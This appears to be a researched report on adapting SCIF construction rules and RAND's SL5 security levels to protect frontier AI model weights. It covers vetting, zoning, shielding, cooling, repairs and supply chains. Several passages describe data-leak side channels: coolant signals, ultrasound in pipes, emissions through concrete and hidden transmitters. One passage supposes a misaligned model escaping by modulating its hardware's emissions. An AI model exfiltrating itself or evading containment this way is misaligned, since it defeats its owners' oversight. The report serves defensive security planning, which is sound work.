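A company can rent space in a shared SCIF instead of building its own. Plante Moran recommends this to firms that cannot afford to build before they know whether they have won a contract. Some landlords build SCIFs before they have a tenant, and a broker told Bisnow that one such landlord in Northern Virginia has almost no vacant space. Nooks, founded in 2021, rents out shared workspaces for classified projects near Washington and in Colorado and is building a third in California. INSA, an association of intelligence contractors and officials, also recommends shared SCIFs, mainly as a way to attract and keep cleared staff.

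In a law for fiscal year 2025, Congress set up a pilot program that lets small contractors and universities use another company's facilities and classified computers for Secret and Top Secret work. The Information Security Oversight Office reports that one design for these sites keeps no data on the premises and connects users to remote classified systems.

A rented SCIF would be useful to an AI lab that has a small intelligence contract or whose cleared staff need somewhere to hear classified briefings about threats to the company. The lab would avoid the cost and delay of building a room for a few meetings a month. Renting would not solve the problem of securing the weights, however. The lab would still need a government sponsor for its classified work, its neighbors would be other companies, and an office suite lacks the power and cooling for a large group of AI servers.

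## Proposals to adopt the standard for AI labs

People who talk about putting AI "in a SCIF" may mean any of four things, from a government data center that costs tens of billions of dollars to a small room where an outside tester can examine a model.

| Proposal | What would be inside | Main threat | Who would own it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortress data center for a national project | Clusters that train and run the most capable models | Espionage and sabotage by a rival state | The US government |
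| Private facility built to ICD 705 | A company's most capable models and every office connected to them | Theft by a rival state, and possibly sabotage | The AI company |
| Secure room for researchers | Computers with free access to the weights | Employees who copy the weights | The AI company |
| Secure room or locked-down laptop for outside evaluators | A terminal for testing a model | Outsiders who leak what they learn | A lab, university or other host |

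A fortress would have to go well beyond ICD 705, while the rooms for researchers and evaluators need only parts of it.

### RAND's physical measures

The link between SCIFs and model weights comes from the top of RAND's five-level scale. The measures lower down are much more ordinary.

| Level | Main physical measures |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Most copies are in standard cloud data centers, which have guards |
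| SL2 | Data centers admit only authorized people and log visitors; offices have cameras, alarms, guards and ID readers |
| SL3 | Every path from a public space to the machines has at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints; staff look for intruders about every hour and for unauthorized devices about every month |
| SL4 | Neither one person nor two acting together can reach the weights without further approval; phones, laptops and memory sticks stay away from the machines |
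| SL5 | Several armed guards are on duty at all times; nobody works on the system alone; staff inspect equipment about every week for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables |

A company that rents space from a standard cloud provider already meets the SL2 rule for data centers. At SL4, the weights may not share a room with untrusted machines, be visible through a window or be separated from a stranger's office by only a thin wall. RAND says SL4 does not require full protection against electromagnetic leakage, and gives a SCIF as an example of what a lab can do without. A lab can therefore try to stop most state-sponsored operations without adopting ICD 705.

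For SL5, RAND refers readers to the Tech Spec and advises them to ask government bodies for the full requirements. It says government accreditation is not necessary, so it is recommending a SCIF-grade facility rather than an accredited SCIF. Some of its SL5 measures, such as the ban on working alone, are stricter than ordinary SCIF rules.

### A fortress for a national project

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He wrote, "Somewhere in a SCIF, the endgame will be on," in a summary published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024).

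In the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that labs at the time could barely keep out amateurs using borrowed tools, let alone the full force of China's Ministry of State Security. He considered research secrets more urgent to protect than weights, because labs were already developing the key techniques for AGI, while the weights most worth stealing did not yet exist. This reasoning supports securing offices more strongly than it supports securing server halls.

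*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examines how a national project could protect itself against China and finds much of the danger in the supply chain. Data centers built from existing components could contain hidden Chinese devices, and moving production to the United States would take years. According to TIME's article on the report, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, one attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. China might then delay the replacement parts. The public version of the report omits the attack's details, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

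SCIF walls do little against attacks on power equipment or against tampered components, because generators and transformers usually stand outside the walls and the owner allows the components inside.

An ordinary SCIF in the United States can have walls of wallboard on studs. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes buildings with thick concrete walls, some of them underground, and armed guards at the entrance. Such SCIFs exist, but this popular image adds to the confusion. The article is right that a national AI project would need more than most SCIFs provide. The project would need its own servers with no outside connection, and investigators would have to look for back doors in the equipment.

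Nevo, the first-named author of RAND's 2024 report, made the most concrete proposal for government facilities in 2025. It has three stages:

1. The Departments of Defense and Energy and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works on AI testing and standards, study whether an SL5 data center is feasible and whether an existing site could be converted.
2. One of the two departments builds or funds small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones from scratch. They would serve government clients and could take in a model that turned out to be dangerous only after its training.
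3. The government builds full-scale sites with industry, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. It would own them, while public-private partnerships would operate them, as they do the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

The pilots are the strongest part of the plan, because they would test the design before the government spends most of the money. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* develops a similar inference-only design. Government ownership would also bring in accrediting officials, security clearances and classified threat information. Nevo also proposes quarterly exercises in which the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using methods commercial testers cannot match.

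However, the plan protects only models that are moved into these sites. A company that trains a model in its own data center has already exposed the weights there for months before moving it. Nevo answers that the government should develop the tools now and decide later whether to require them. This avoids slowing the industry today but leaves current models where they are.

### Rooms for researchers

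Researchers sometimes need to run unusual code on a model's weights, for example to study how the model represents a concept. Many of the programs they use for this give them full access to the weights, which also lets them copy the weights.

From SL3 upward, RAND gives companies three ways to prevent this. A company can restrict researchers to a few approved functions that are hard to misuse, or let them run any code but limit how much output they can take away. It can also set up an isolated room where researchers can run any code and see any output, but the computers have no network connection to the outside and nobody may bring in or take out electronic storage. RAND would limit this last kind of access to 50 people.

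This room's security depends mainly on the search at the door, and RAND expects such searches to become harder as electronics shrink. A company that copied only the SCIF rules would have a less secure version of the room, because those rules rely partly on staff to obey the device ban. Even a strict search protects only the weights, since researchers can still leave with ideas they remember.

### Rooms and laptops for outside evaluators

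AI companies sometimes ask outsiders to test a model for dangerous abilities before its release. Giving these auditors more access lets them find more, but also lets them leak more. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests having auditors work in SCIFs near AI companies and at universities. They could work as they liked inside but could not carry paper or memory sticks in or out. A cheaper alternative is a hardened laptop with no ports for other devices and a very limited operating system.

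The essay says that SCIFs give a lot of security for little investment, but it leaves the cost analysis for later. At $1,000 per square foot, a 300-square-foot room would cost $300,000 before rent, guards and maintenance, and Plante Moran says small SCIFs often exceed that rate. A large lab can afford this, but most academic groups cannot unless they share the room. The laptop costs much less, but it cannot stop someone from photographing its screen at home.

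Evaluator rooms also conflict with the strictest security plans. From SL4 upward, RAND bars third parties from the weights and from the area where the company keeps them. Evaluators would have to send their tests through a restricted interface, which rules out some of the deeper examinations that would justify a secure room. Under the SL5 Standard, outsiders could enter a protected area only with a continuous company escort, and the company would log everything they did. An evaluator who wants to keep test questions secret from the developer would prefer a room at a university, but that room could not connect to a company network that has no outside connections.

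### The draft SL5 Standard

The most detailed plan for a private facility comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group wants US labs to be able to switch on SL5 protection within three to six months of deciding to. No company can plan and build a SCIF-grade data center in six months, so a lab would have to build one before knowing that it needed it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore devote the first draft to measures that take years to arrange, including buildings and special chips.

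The proponents mainly have in mind a lab close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a lab to get more value from using its models internally than from selling access to them, which would make a closed facility more practical for it than for a company that depends on customers.

*About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still lists the draft as version 0.1 after an update on 4 June 2026. Most of the draft adds instructions to a catalog of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The catalog has no direct equivalent for rules on building a facility, so the draft takes those from ICD 705.

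The draft cites the 2016 edition of ICS 705-2, which the government revised in 2022, and version 1.5 of the Tech Spec rather than 1.5.1. The difference hardly matters for the walls, but a company should check the draft's references before copying them into a building contract.

### Three substitutions

The draft adapts ICD 705 to a private company mainly by replacing three terms.

| In the government's rules | In the SL5 Standard |
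|---|---|
| Classified information | "SL5-protected information": the most capable models and related secrets |
| Accrediting official | The company's chief security officer or site security manager |
| Security clearance | The company's own top vetting level, SenL-5 |

The first substitution lets an AI company choose the level of ability at which a model needs SL5 protection, whereas a defense contractor cannot declassify the government's documents. The company could set that level high enough to keep a profitable model outside the rules. Publishing the threshold, or requiring an outside body to approve it, would make this harder.

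Replacing the accrediting official with a company employee creates the conflict of interest described earlier.

Thiergart and colleagues propose five sensitivity levels for clearances, from SenL-1 for ordinary staff to SenL-5 for the people entrusted with the weights. Everyone would fill in a private version of the SF-86, the government's long clearance questionnaire. At the two highest levels, investigators would also interview applicants and their references. The company would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

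Private investigators can use only sources that are lawfully open to them, so they can telephone a former employer but cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's contacts with a foreign service. The paper concedes that private vetting may be too weak against the states it is meant to stop, and that companies may need government help or a new law. Private vetting is the least convincing of the substitutions because a background check depends on the records available to the investigator, while a properly built wall works the same way whoever owns it.

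### Red Zones, Black Zones and Weight Enclaves

A Red Zone is any area from which someone can reach protected information over the network, even if the weights are stored elsewhere. An office in San Francisco, for example, must be built to the same standard as the data center if one of its computers can connect to the protected network. A Black Zone has no such connection and can be in the same building as a Red Zone.

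All the protected computers belong to one network, the SL5 Network, which is air-gapped from the outside world but can include encrypted links between the company's own sites. Within this network, Weight Enclaves hold the machines that work directly on the weights, including those that train and run the model. Each enclave must be in a single facility and may not be networked directly to another enclave.

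A researcher in San Francisco could fine-tune a protected model in another state without entering the hall where its weights are kept. The researcher would write the code on a wired computer in a Red Zone office. The code would travel over an encrypted link to the data center, where it must pass testing and receive a digital signature before it can run in the Weight Enclave. Results can come back, but the enclave's outgoing connection is too slow to carry the weights in any useful time.

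The public cannot reach anything on the SL5 Network, so a company cannot serve outside customers from it. A company that also sells access to a protected model has to keep another copy on a less protected network. The standard suits a model kept for internal research much better than one with millions of users.

The zone rules also fit poorly with the vetting levels. SenL-5 is meant for a small group of people who look after the weights, yet only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Since every office with access to the protected network is a Red Zone, a lab would have to vet most of its researchers to the highest level or escort them at work. A later version could solve this by allowing SenL-4 staff into Red Zone offices unescorted and reserving SenL-5 for the Weight Enclaves.

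### Doors, guards and cables

The walls of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier, as in a SCIF. The draft is stricter about windows, which it prohibits unless a safety code requires them. Any required windows must not open and must block radio signals and the view from outside.

The draft copies the government's response times of 5 minutes for open storage and 15 minutes for closed storage, but does not specify which applies to a server running in an empty hall. It should require 5 minutes. It should also rule out the government's concession for security in depth, which a company could otherwise claim by citing the Tech Spec.

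Every entrance and exit must have an access control vestibule, or mantrap, which is a small space between two doors that cannot both be open at once. Sensors check that one person has not followed another in, and each person must prove their identity in at least two ways. Vestibules could also delay a thief on the way out. In the earlier example of a stolen drive, guards arrived two minutes too late, and a locked vestibule could have delayed the thief that long. Emergency exits would need an exception so that people can leave quickly in a fire.

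The draft requires two authorized people to be present in a Red Zone "at all times." Taken literally, this means the room can never be empty. Staffing two posts around the clock takes 17,520 hours a year, or about ten full-time employees at 1,800 hours each, for every Red Zone. The intended rule is probably that nobody may be inside alone, which would be much cheaper in a server hall that technicians visit only for repairs. The wording also affects construction, because a room that is never empty might qualify as a continuous operation, which can have lighter walls.

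The two-person rule makes theft harder for a lone insider, who would need an accomplice or an inattentive colleague. It does not help if the second person cannot tell a routine repair from a theft, so at least one of the two should know which drives the technician has come to replace.

Another rule bans wireless equipment, cameras, microphones and video-conference systems from Red Zones. It appears in a section on equipment for remote meetings, and it is unclear in the draft whether it also covers security cameras. A company would want cameras in the server hall to support the two-person rule, so the ban needs clarifying.

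An attacker can get data from a Red Zone without entering it, through the cables that leave it. For cables carrying traffic from a Weight Enclave, the draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires a protected distribution system, meaning hardened pipes or alarms that detect tampering. It requires this even when the traffic is encrypted, including between buildings, whereas an ordinary SCIF needs such a system only for unencrypted traffic. The extra layer makes sense if the attacker may know of a flaw in the encryption that is not public.

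Enclosing a cable in an alarmed pipe is not feasible across several states, so the draft relies on at least two encryption devices in a row between distant sites. Each comes from a different supplier, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. According to the draft, even this might not stop a leading nation-state. The draft should also clarify whether the rule about protected cables applies to enclave traffic on these long routes, because its overview describes such cables as a measure for nearby connections.

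The draft SL5 Standard requires files too large for an enclave's outgoing connection to travel on encrypted drives. RAND is stricter, allowing storage devices to leave an isolated network only if they hold less than a hundredth of the capacity needed for the weights, except for special hardware that can run a model but never release it. For a two-terabyte model, each device could hold no more than 20 gigabytes, so a thief would need at least 100 of them. Under the SL5 Standard, one courier could carry the whole model. Encryption protects the model if the drive is stolen, provided the key travels separately, but the draft specifies only "appropriate physical safeguards" for the journey.

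### Why the right subset depends on the threat

Thiergart and colleagues ask companies to adopt only a subset of ICD 705. The right subset, they say, depends on whether a company is worried only about the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also about stolen research ideas, sabotage and "autonomy threats," in which an AI system acts against its owner. They do not say which rules go with which threat, but the purpose of each rule suggests which threats it addresses.

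| Threat | Most useful parts of ICD 705 | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights and keys | Walls, alarms, door controls, device rules, shielding for keys | Theft over a network |
| Theft of research ideas | Soundproofing, telephone rules, searches for hidden devices, shielded offices | What staff remember and repeat elsewhere |
| Sabotage | Door controls and escorts | Power and cooling outside the walls, tampered components |
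| An AI system acting against its owner | Shielding and the ban on wireless equipment | Misuse of the connections the system needs for its work |

A company worried only about theft of the weights could leave out soundproofing in the server hall and spend the money on alarms and a faster guard response.

Protecting against sabotage would require larger changes to the design. SCIF rules mainly keep information from getting out. An intelligence agency can often keep a second copy of a report elsewhere in case a fire destroys the room, and a lab can do the same with its weights, but the lab cannot easily replace a data center during a training run. It would have to guard electrical transformers, cooling equipment and fuel, which a SCIF perimeter may not include. A saboteur might also alter training data or code without damaging any equipment, and the lab would not detect this with walls alone.

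The threat from an AI system is the furthest from those ICD 705 was written to address, because the adversary is already inside the facility. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that an advanced model might send messages by varying the electromagnetic signals from its own hardware, which is one of their reasons for shielding racks as well as rooms. Nobody has shown a model doing this to escape from a secure facility. The draft contains no measures designed specifically for misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and leaves such measures to later versions.

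Because of these gaps, the draft SL5 Standard suggests that SL5 may need an updated ICD 705, with additional rules for AI data centers and for offices where staff work on AI. Neither the existing rules nor the draft says how to separate the power, cooling and fire-suppression systems that several Red Zones share. The government's unfinished ICS 705-5, on data centers that handle SCI, might partly answer this. Until then, each company has to choose its own subset of the rules, and two buildings that both claim to follow the SL5 Standard could differ considerably. The next version should include a table of required rules for each threat, so that customers and regulators know what a company's claim covers.

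### What the government has published

The federal AI Action Plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. NIST took a step toward them in July 2026 with a draft of SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. In it, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) acknowledge that the field lacks established standards, guidelines and best practices.

Their draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a related initiative, so it contains almost nothing on the subjects ICD 705 covers. The public could comment until 25 September 2026. NIST's publications are voluntary for companies outside government, so even a final version would not bind an AI lab.

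NIST's draft also divides a data center into zones, but by what the computers do rather than by physical barriers. The Computing Zone trains and runs models, the Data Storage Zone holds the files, and the Management Zone lets administrators control the system. The Access Zone receives requests from users. It has no counterpart in the SL5 Network, which accepts no connections from the public.

The two drafts also differ on training a model across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson describe the practice as a way around limits on power and cooling, and cite Microsoft, which links data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables. They warn that attackers could intercept traffic on such links. Thiergart and colleagues would forbid direct links between Weight Enclaves. They suggest sites might instead exchange updates daily on physical drives, but call the idea speculative. A company that already trains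 across several sites would find NIST's approach much easier to adopt, though it offers less protection against the most capable states.

The drafts complement each other more than they compete. A lab could combine them, because NIST plans to build on its earlier security guidance for supercomputers and most of the SL5 Standard consists of additions to a NIST catalog. For the building itself, the SL5 Standard is the more useful guide until NIST's related initiative produces something comparable, although the task force cannot enforce it.

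### What the labs have promised

Public commitments from AI companies fall far short of both RAND's SL5 and the draft standard. In 2025 Nevo examined version 2 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which set out how the companies will handle dangerous models. For models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, DeepMind planned to reach SL2, which requires guards and controlled entry but not special walls or shielding. According to Nevo, OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

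Wilkins reports in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI installed fingerprint readers around its offices and set up isolated computer systems after saying that Chinese rivals had targeted it. These measures resemble some of the SCIF rules, but the article does not show how thick the walls are, how quickly guards respond or whether the same measures protect every copy of the weights. OpenAI has also made no public promise to keep the measures, so it could remove them.

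Nevo gives two reasons why companies promise so little. If a foreign state steals or tampers with a model, the public bears much of the harm, so the company has too little reason to pay for prevention. A company that spends heavily on security also risks falling behind competitors that don't. For these reasons, labs seem unlikely to build SCIF-grade facilities on a large scale unless they come to see theft as a threat to their own business or the government requires all of them to do so at once.

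Security specialists at the labs have nevertheless helped write the stricter rules. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Dane Stuckey, and Anthropic's deputy CISO, Jason Clinton, but note that those thanked do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft. The specialists' involvement makes the requirements more likely to be technically realistic, but it does not commit the labs to paying for them. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, another essay on LessWrong, estimates that frontier companies are at least several years away from even a reduced version of RAND's SL5 measures.

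## Building a data center to the standard

A lab that wants to train a frontier model inside a SCIF-grade facility has to apply rules written for offices to an industrial plant. The largest AI sites draw hundreds of megawatts, and companies are now building for a gigawatt or more. At that size, the walls are fairly easy to build, but it is hard to control everything that has to pass through them, including heat, electricity, data, spare parts and several thousand builders.

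According to ASHRAE, an association of heating and cooling engineers, efficient liquid-cooled sites draw about 1.1 watts for every watt that reaches the computers. A site like this that draws one gigawatt has roughly 910 megawatts for computing. If each rack takes 130 kilowatts and holds 72 accelerators, the site has about 7,000 racks and 500,000 accelerators.

### Heat and power

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center tells builders to minimize openings in a SCIF's floor and ceiling, and most ducts larger than 96 square inches need bars or mesh. KL Security, a vendor, adds that builders must close any gap between the duct and the surrounding wall. An office with a few air vents can easily follow these rules.

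Cooling one megawatt of equipment with outside air that warms by 15 degrees Celsius on the way through takes about 55 cubic meters of air per second. At five meters per second, that air needs an opening of 11 square meters, almost 180 times the size at which the bars are required. Water that warms by 10 degrees can carry the same heat through a pipe about 11 centimeters wide, plus a second pipe for the return.

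The industry has already moved toward the kind of cooling that suits a SCIF. ASHRAE describes direct-to-chip liquid cooling, in which pumps push liquid through plates mounted on the chips, as the standard for AI. Some parts still need moving air, but fans can circulate it within the hall and over water-filled coils that absorb its heat. The hall then needs little outside air beyond what its staff need to breathe. Converting an older hall cooled by outside air would be much harder.

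Cooling water can carry signals as well as heat. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys ways a data center's owner could sneak data past inspectors enforcing an international AI agreement. It estimates that a transmitter hidden in a server could send hundreds of thousands of bits per second as voltage changes in the coolant. Ultrasound also travels well along water-filled pipes. Builders can weaken the electrical signal by grounding the pipes and the water to the enclosure, and interrupt the sound by letting the water fall through air into a tank. Both attacks require someone to plant special hardware, so they matter mainly to a company that doubts its suppliers or technicians.

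Supplying power is harder. In a SCIF that needs electromagnetic protection, electricity should enter at a single point and pass through filters. An owner could bring a few high-voltage cables into each hall, but the transformers and the electricians who maintain them would then be inside the perimeter. The owner could instead enclose the racks in groups of eight, but each group in MIRI's reference layout has 64 power cables, so the one-gigawatt site would need about 56,000 filtered cables. MIRI expects filters to be one of the largest costs of its design, because manufacturers mostly build them by hand to order. Higher-voltage distribution should help because it delivers the same power with less current and copper, and ASHRAE reports growing use of 800-volt direct current.

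### Radio shielding and fiber

The SCIF rules give a data center's designer little help with radio shielding. In Compliance points out that ICD 705 identifies a radio barrier for the walls but sets no requirements for shielded doors, filters or air vents. The barrier also goes between two layers of wallboard, so the screws that hold the second layer pierce it. These weaknesses may be tolerable in an office far from its neighbors, but in a data center most of the leakage would occur at the doors, filters and vents.

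Data can still leak through concrete. MIRI cites the BitJabber experiment, in which software made ordinary memory chips transmit 100,000 bits per second through a 15-centimeter concrete wall. At that rate, a two-terabyte model would take about five years to leak, so the danger is again mainly to keys.

A company could follow the draft SL5 Standard and put its racks in enclosures that meet NSA 94-106. MIRI warns that AI racks need so much airflow, power and fiber that every opening would need complex treatment to comply. It proposes a cheaper design in which sheet metal surrounds eight racks, cables and air pass through channels with at least two right-angle bends, and a jammer inside masks stray signals with noise. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group of eight, or 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' price of $4 million each. The parts for the whole one-gigawatt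 site would cost $31 million to $131 million.

The price is low partly because MIRI accepts a leak of a few thousand bits per second. This is acceptable to an inspector because nobody can secretly train a large model over such a slow link. At 5,000 bits per second, a two-terabyte model would take about a century to leak, so the design would also protect the weights reasonably well. Encryption keys would still need stronger shielding. The cost estimate comes from a three-week research project, and nobody has built a prototype.

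Optical fiber needs only small holes in the secure perimeter, but training uses a lot of fiber. MIRI expects a group of eight racks to need a handful of links to the outside when answering users' requests, and hundreds during training. The owner of a training site should therefore draw the perimeter around a whole building, so that most of the fiber can stay inside. Where fiber crosses the perimeter, the owner can use trusted equipment to convert each light signal to electricity and back, which blocks any signal hidden at another wavelength.

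### Repairs

The SCIF rules are written for sites where outsiders visit rarely enough for cleared staff to escort them. Hardware in large clusters fails too often for that. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips in 2024, and attributed about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. At the same rate, a site with 500,000 chips would have about 185 hardware faults a day. Some would need only a restart, and newer chips may fail less often.

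If each repair took two people an hour, the site would need 370 person-hours a day, or about 46 eight-hour shifts. The escort rule that Thiergart and colleagues propose would cover even the manufacturers' engineers. The company would have to vet dozens of technicians as thoroughly as it vets the people it trusts with the weights.

Each repair also gives a thief or saboteur an opportunity, because a new part goes in and an old one comes out. A storage drive keeps its data without power, so the company should destroy failed drives on site. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a failed accelerator is safer to return to the manufacturer.

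The company could also let faults accumulate and repair them once a week. If each fault disabled a tray of four accelerators until the next visit, about 1 percent of the site's accelerators would be idle by the end of the week. That is a modest loss in exchange for limiting strangers' access to the hall to one day a week, and the visit could coincide with the weekly equipment inspection that RAND recommends at SL5. This approach requires enough spare parts inside the perimeter and training software that can work around failed chips.

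### Builders, suppliers and utilities

A SCIF's construction security plan may include identity checks, random searches and vehicle inspections. The accrediting official may also ask for construction surveillance technicians to watch the workers. During a renovation, barriers must separate the builders from staff already working with SCI. These measures are practical for an office suite, but a one-gigawatt campus needs thousands of builders over several years, and its owner will want to start using the first hall while builders are still working on the next.

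The owner can give each new hall its own fence, gate and power supply and treat it as a renovation next to a working SCIF. Strict checks can then begin when builders start on the halls that will hold weights, and the warehouses and parking lots can have ordinary security. ASHRAE also reports that more companies are assembling parts of data centers in factories and delivering them as modules. That reduces the number of people on site, but the National Counterintelligence and Security Center says that building a SCIF elsewhere does not exempt it from the rules, so the owner would need inspectors in the factory too.

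The standard has a gap in how it handles imported parts. The Tech Spec covers secure procurement, transport and storage of construction materials in its chapters on SCIFs abroad, because the government expects tampering there. A domestic data center faces a similar danger, since IAPS found that AI data centers depend on some components from China. IAPS is especially worried about back doors in cables, cooling and power systems, and warns that products made elsewhere may also be vulnerable.

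IAPS wants governments to map these dependencies and move production to more trusted countries. Nevo proposes lists of trusted suppliers and a strategic reserve of critical parts. In *Security*, Thiergart (2025) told a conference audience that the industry does not have time to bring the supply chain to the United States and needs other safeguards to compensate.

Inspection is one such safeguard, but it is better at detecting widespread tampering than a few altered devices. If a fraction *p* of the devices are tampered with and inspectors examine *n* at random, the chance that they find at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided they never miss a flaw. With 1 percent of devices affected, inspecting 300 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But a thief may need only a few bad devices. If ten of the site's 500,000 accelerators contained a hidden transmitter, inspecting 300 would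 give a 0.6 percent chance of finding one. Inspectors might also have to destroy what they examine, so inspecting ten racks at $4 million each could ruin $40 million of hardware.

Sampling therefore discourages large-scale tampering but gives little protection against a targeted attack. A company should assume that some hardware is compromised and focus on preventing it from sending data out. That does not stop sabotage, because a tampered power unit can fail on a set date without sending anything.

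Halls on one campus normally share a substation, cooling plant and fire-suppression system. A shared pipe can carry a signal from one hall to another, and a shared control system lets one intruder shut down several halls. The Tech Spec calls for owners to document the outside connections of such systems, but *Open Questions* offers no method for isolating them.

One solution is to give each Red Zone its own pumps, switchgear and controls inside the perimeter, and take only high-voltage electricity and chilled water from the shared plant. A heat exchanger can keep the two water systems separate. The company pays for duplicate equipment, but the other halls can keep running if it loses one.

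### Models that already run in classified facilities

Governments have some experience with this because they already run commercial AI models on classified computers. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 in a cloud for US intelligence agencies with no connection to the internet. The model could read the files users gave it but did not learn from them. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The laboratory later moved Venado to a classified network. There appears to be no public information about which models the two systems run now.

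In July, NNSA, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, announced plans for two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, called Mission and Vision (NNSA, 2026). Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both on Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. It is unclear from the plans whose AI models the machines will run.

A model used by the military is not necessarily in a SCIF. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT for a Pentagon platform with three million users. Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*, reported that this version was for sensitive but unclassified work. Between unclassified systems and SCIFs are clouds that hold Secret information under a Defense Department standard called Impact Level 6. The *SL5 Control Catalog* uses that standard only as a starting point, because SL5 must withstand more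 capable attackers.

The Microsoft and Los Alamos cases show that a company can deliver a finished model to an isolated government system, that the model can answer questions without the internet, and that people there find it useful enough to keep using such systems. The cases are weaker evidence of how well these installations protect a model from theft. Commercial data centers held copies of the same or similar models, so a spy had easier targets, and no public test has measured how well either installation would resist a serious attempt at theft.

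They provide even less evidence about frontier training. Venado has 2,560 accelerators, about half a percent of the number at the one-gigawatt site. The weapons laboratories have long run large classified simulations behind an air gap. But AI researchers change their code constantly and bring in new data throughout a project, and nobody has publicly shown that a lab can do this at frontier scale inside an accredited facility.

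### RAND's design for inference

In August 2026, RAND avoided the training problem by designing a secure inference data center, intended to meet SL5, that only runs already-trained models. This is a much smaller project than a training site because, according to MIRI, a current rack has enough memory for more than two copies of the largest frontier models. Eight racks would cost about $32 million at MIRI's assumed price and draw roughly a megawatt. They would fit in a large room, the kind of space the SCIF rules were written for.

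The design divides the system into separate parts so that an attacker who takes over one does not control the rest. Some parts communicate through data diodes, which are links that physically carry data in only one direction. A site could use one diode for users' questions and another for the answers. A question would pass through an outer area that checks its format, then cross the first diode to the machines that hold the weights. The answer would leave through the second diode. An outside attacker could not send commands in through the answer link, and the owner could limit that link's speed, as in a Weight Enclave.

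RAND also wants formal verification of the rules the parts follow to exchange data. Engineers state precisely what a component may do, then prove mathematically that its design does nothing else. This is practical only for simple components, which is one reason RAND wants every feature the site does not need removed. The proof covers only the design, and a factory could still produce a chip that differs from it, so the owner also has to check the hardware.

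In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), Steve Comer of RAND and consultant William Young made similar choices for an AI data center under threat from a nation-state. They started from the losses the owner could not accept, rather than from a list of attacks, and cut every step the site could do without. They came to think of the data center as a factory with a fixed process.

| Design choice | Security benefit | What users give up |
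|---|---|---|
| Intermittent service that tolerates delays | No pressure to keep a link open or rush a repair | Immediate answers at any hour |
| Fixed software and no networking | Far fewer ways to attack from outside | Web access and frequent updates |
| Custom, special-purpose equipment | No unused features to exploit | Cheap standard parts |
| Restricted physical inputs | Fewer chances to bring in tampered hardware | Quick upgrades |
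| Very few staff on site | Fewer potential insiders | Fast repairs |

Comer and Young conclude that adding security controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside," which challenges any plan to build a normal AI data center and put SCIF walls around it. Their argument is persuasive for a site with one narrow purpose, but a training site is general-purpose almost by definition, because researchers want to run code on it that nobody has written yet.

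The limits also rule out much commercial use. Guo and Tomlinson describe AI services that fetch company documents or live data before answering, and agents that exchange data with outside systems. A sealed site could use only documents that someone had already brought in. RAND therefore recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

How well a narrow outgoing link protects the weights also depends on how many answers the site sends. An answer of about 750 words takes up roughly 4.5 kilobytes, so a site that gives 10,000 such answers a day sends out 45 megabytes. If the link can carry only that much, a thief who took over all of it would need about 120 years to extract a two-terabyte model. A service that gives a billion answers a day sends out 4.5 terabytes, enough for two copies of the model. A narrow link can therefore protect the weights of a model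 with a few thousand users, but not one with hundreds of millions.

RAND says companies and governments can build such a site today with proven technologies. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, and Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility or plan could both fully use and defend a frontier system. The statements are compatible because the new design gives up full use. But RAND is still asking others to begin detailed design and prototyping. Until someone builds a prototype and skilled attackers try to break it, RAND's claim remains an engineering judgment.

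### Which copies can stay inside

Companies that sell access to a model keep copies in many ordinary data centers. Jang notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that in November 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier lab with partnerships across Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds, and that it uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Each type of chip has its own security design. Housing one copy in a SCIF-grade hall would protect very little while the others remain in ordinary data centers.

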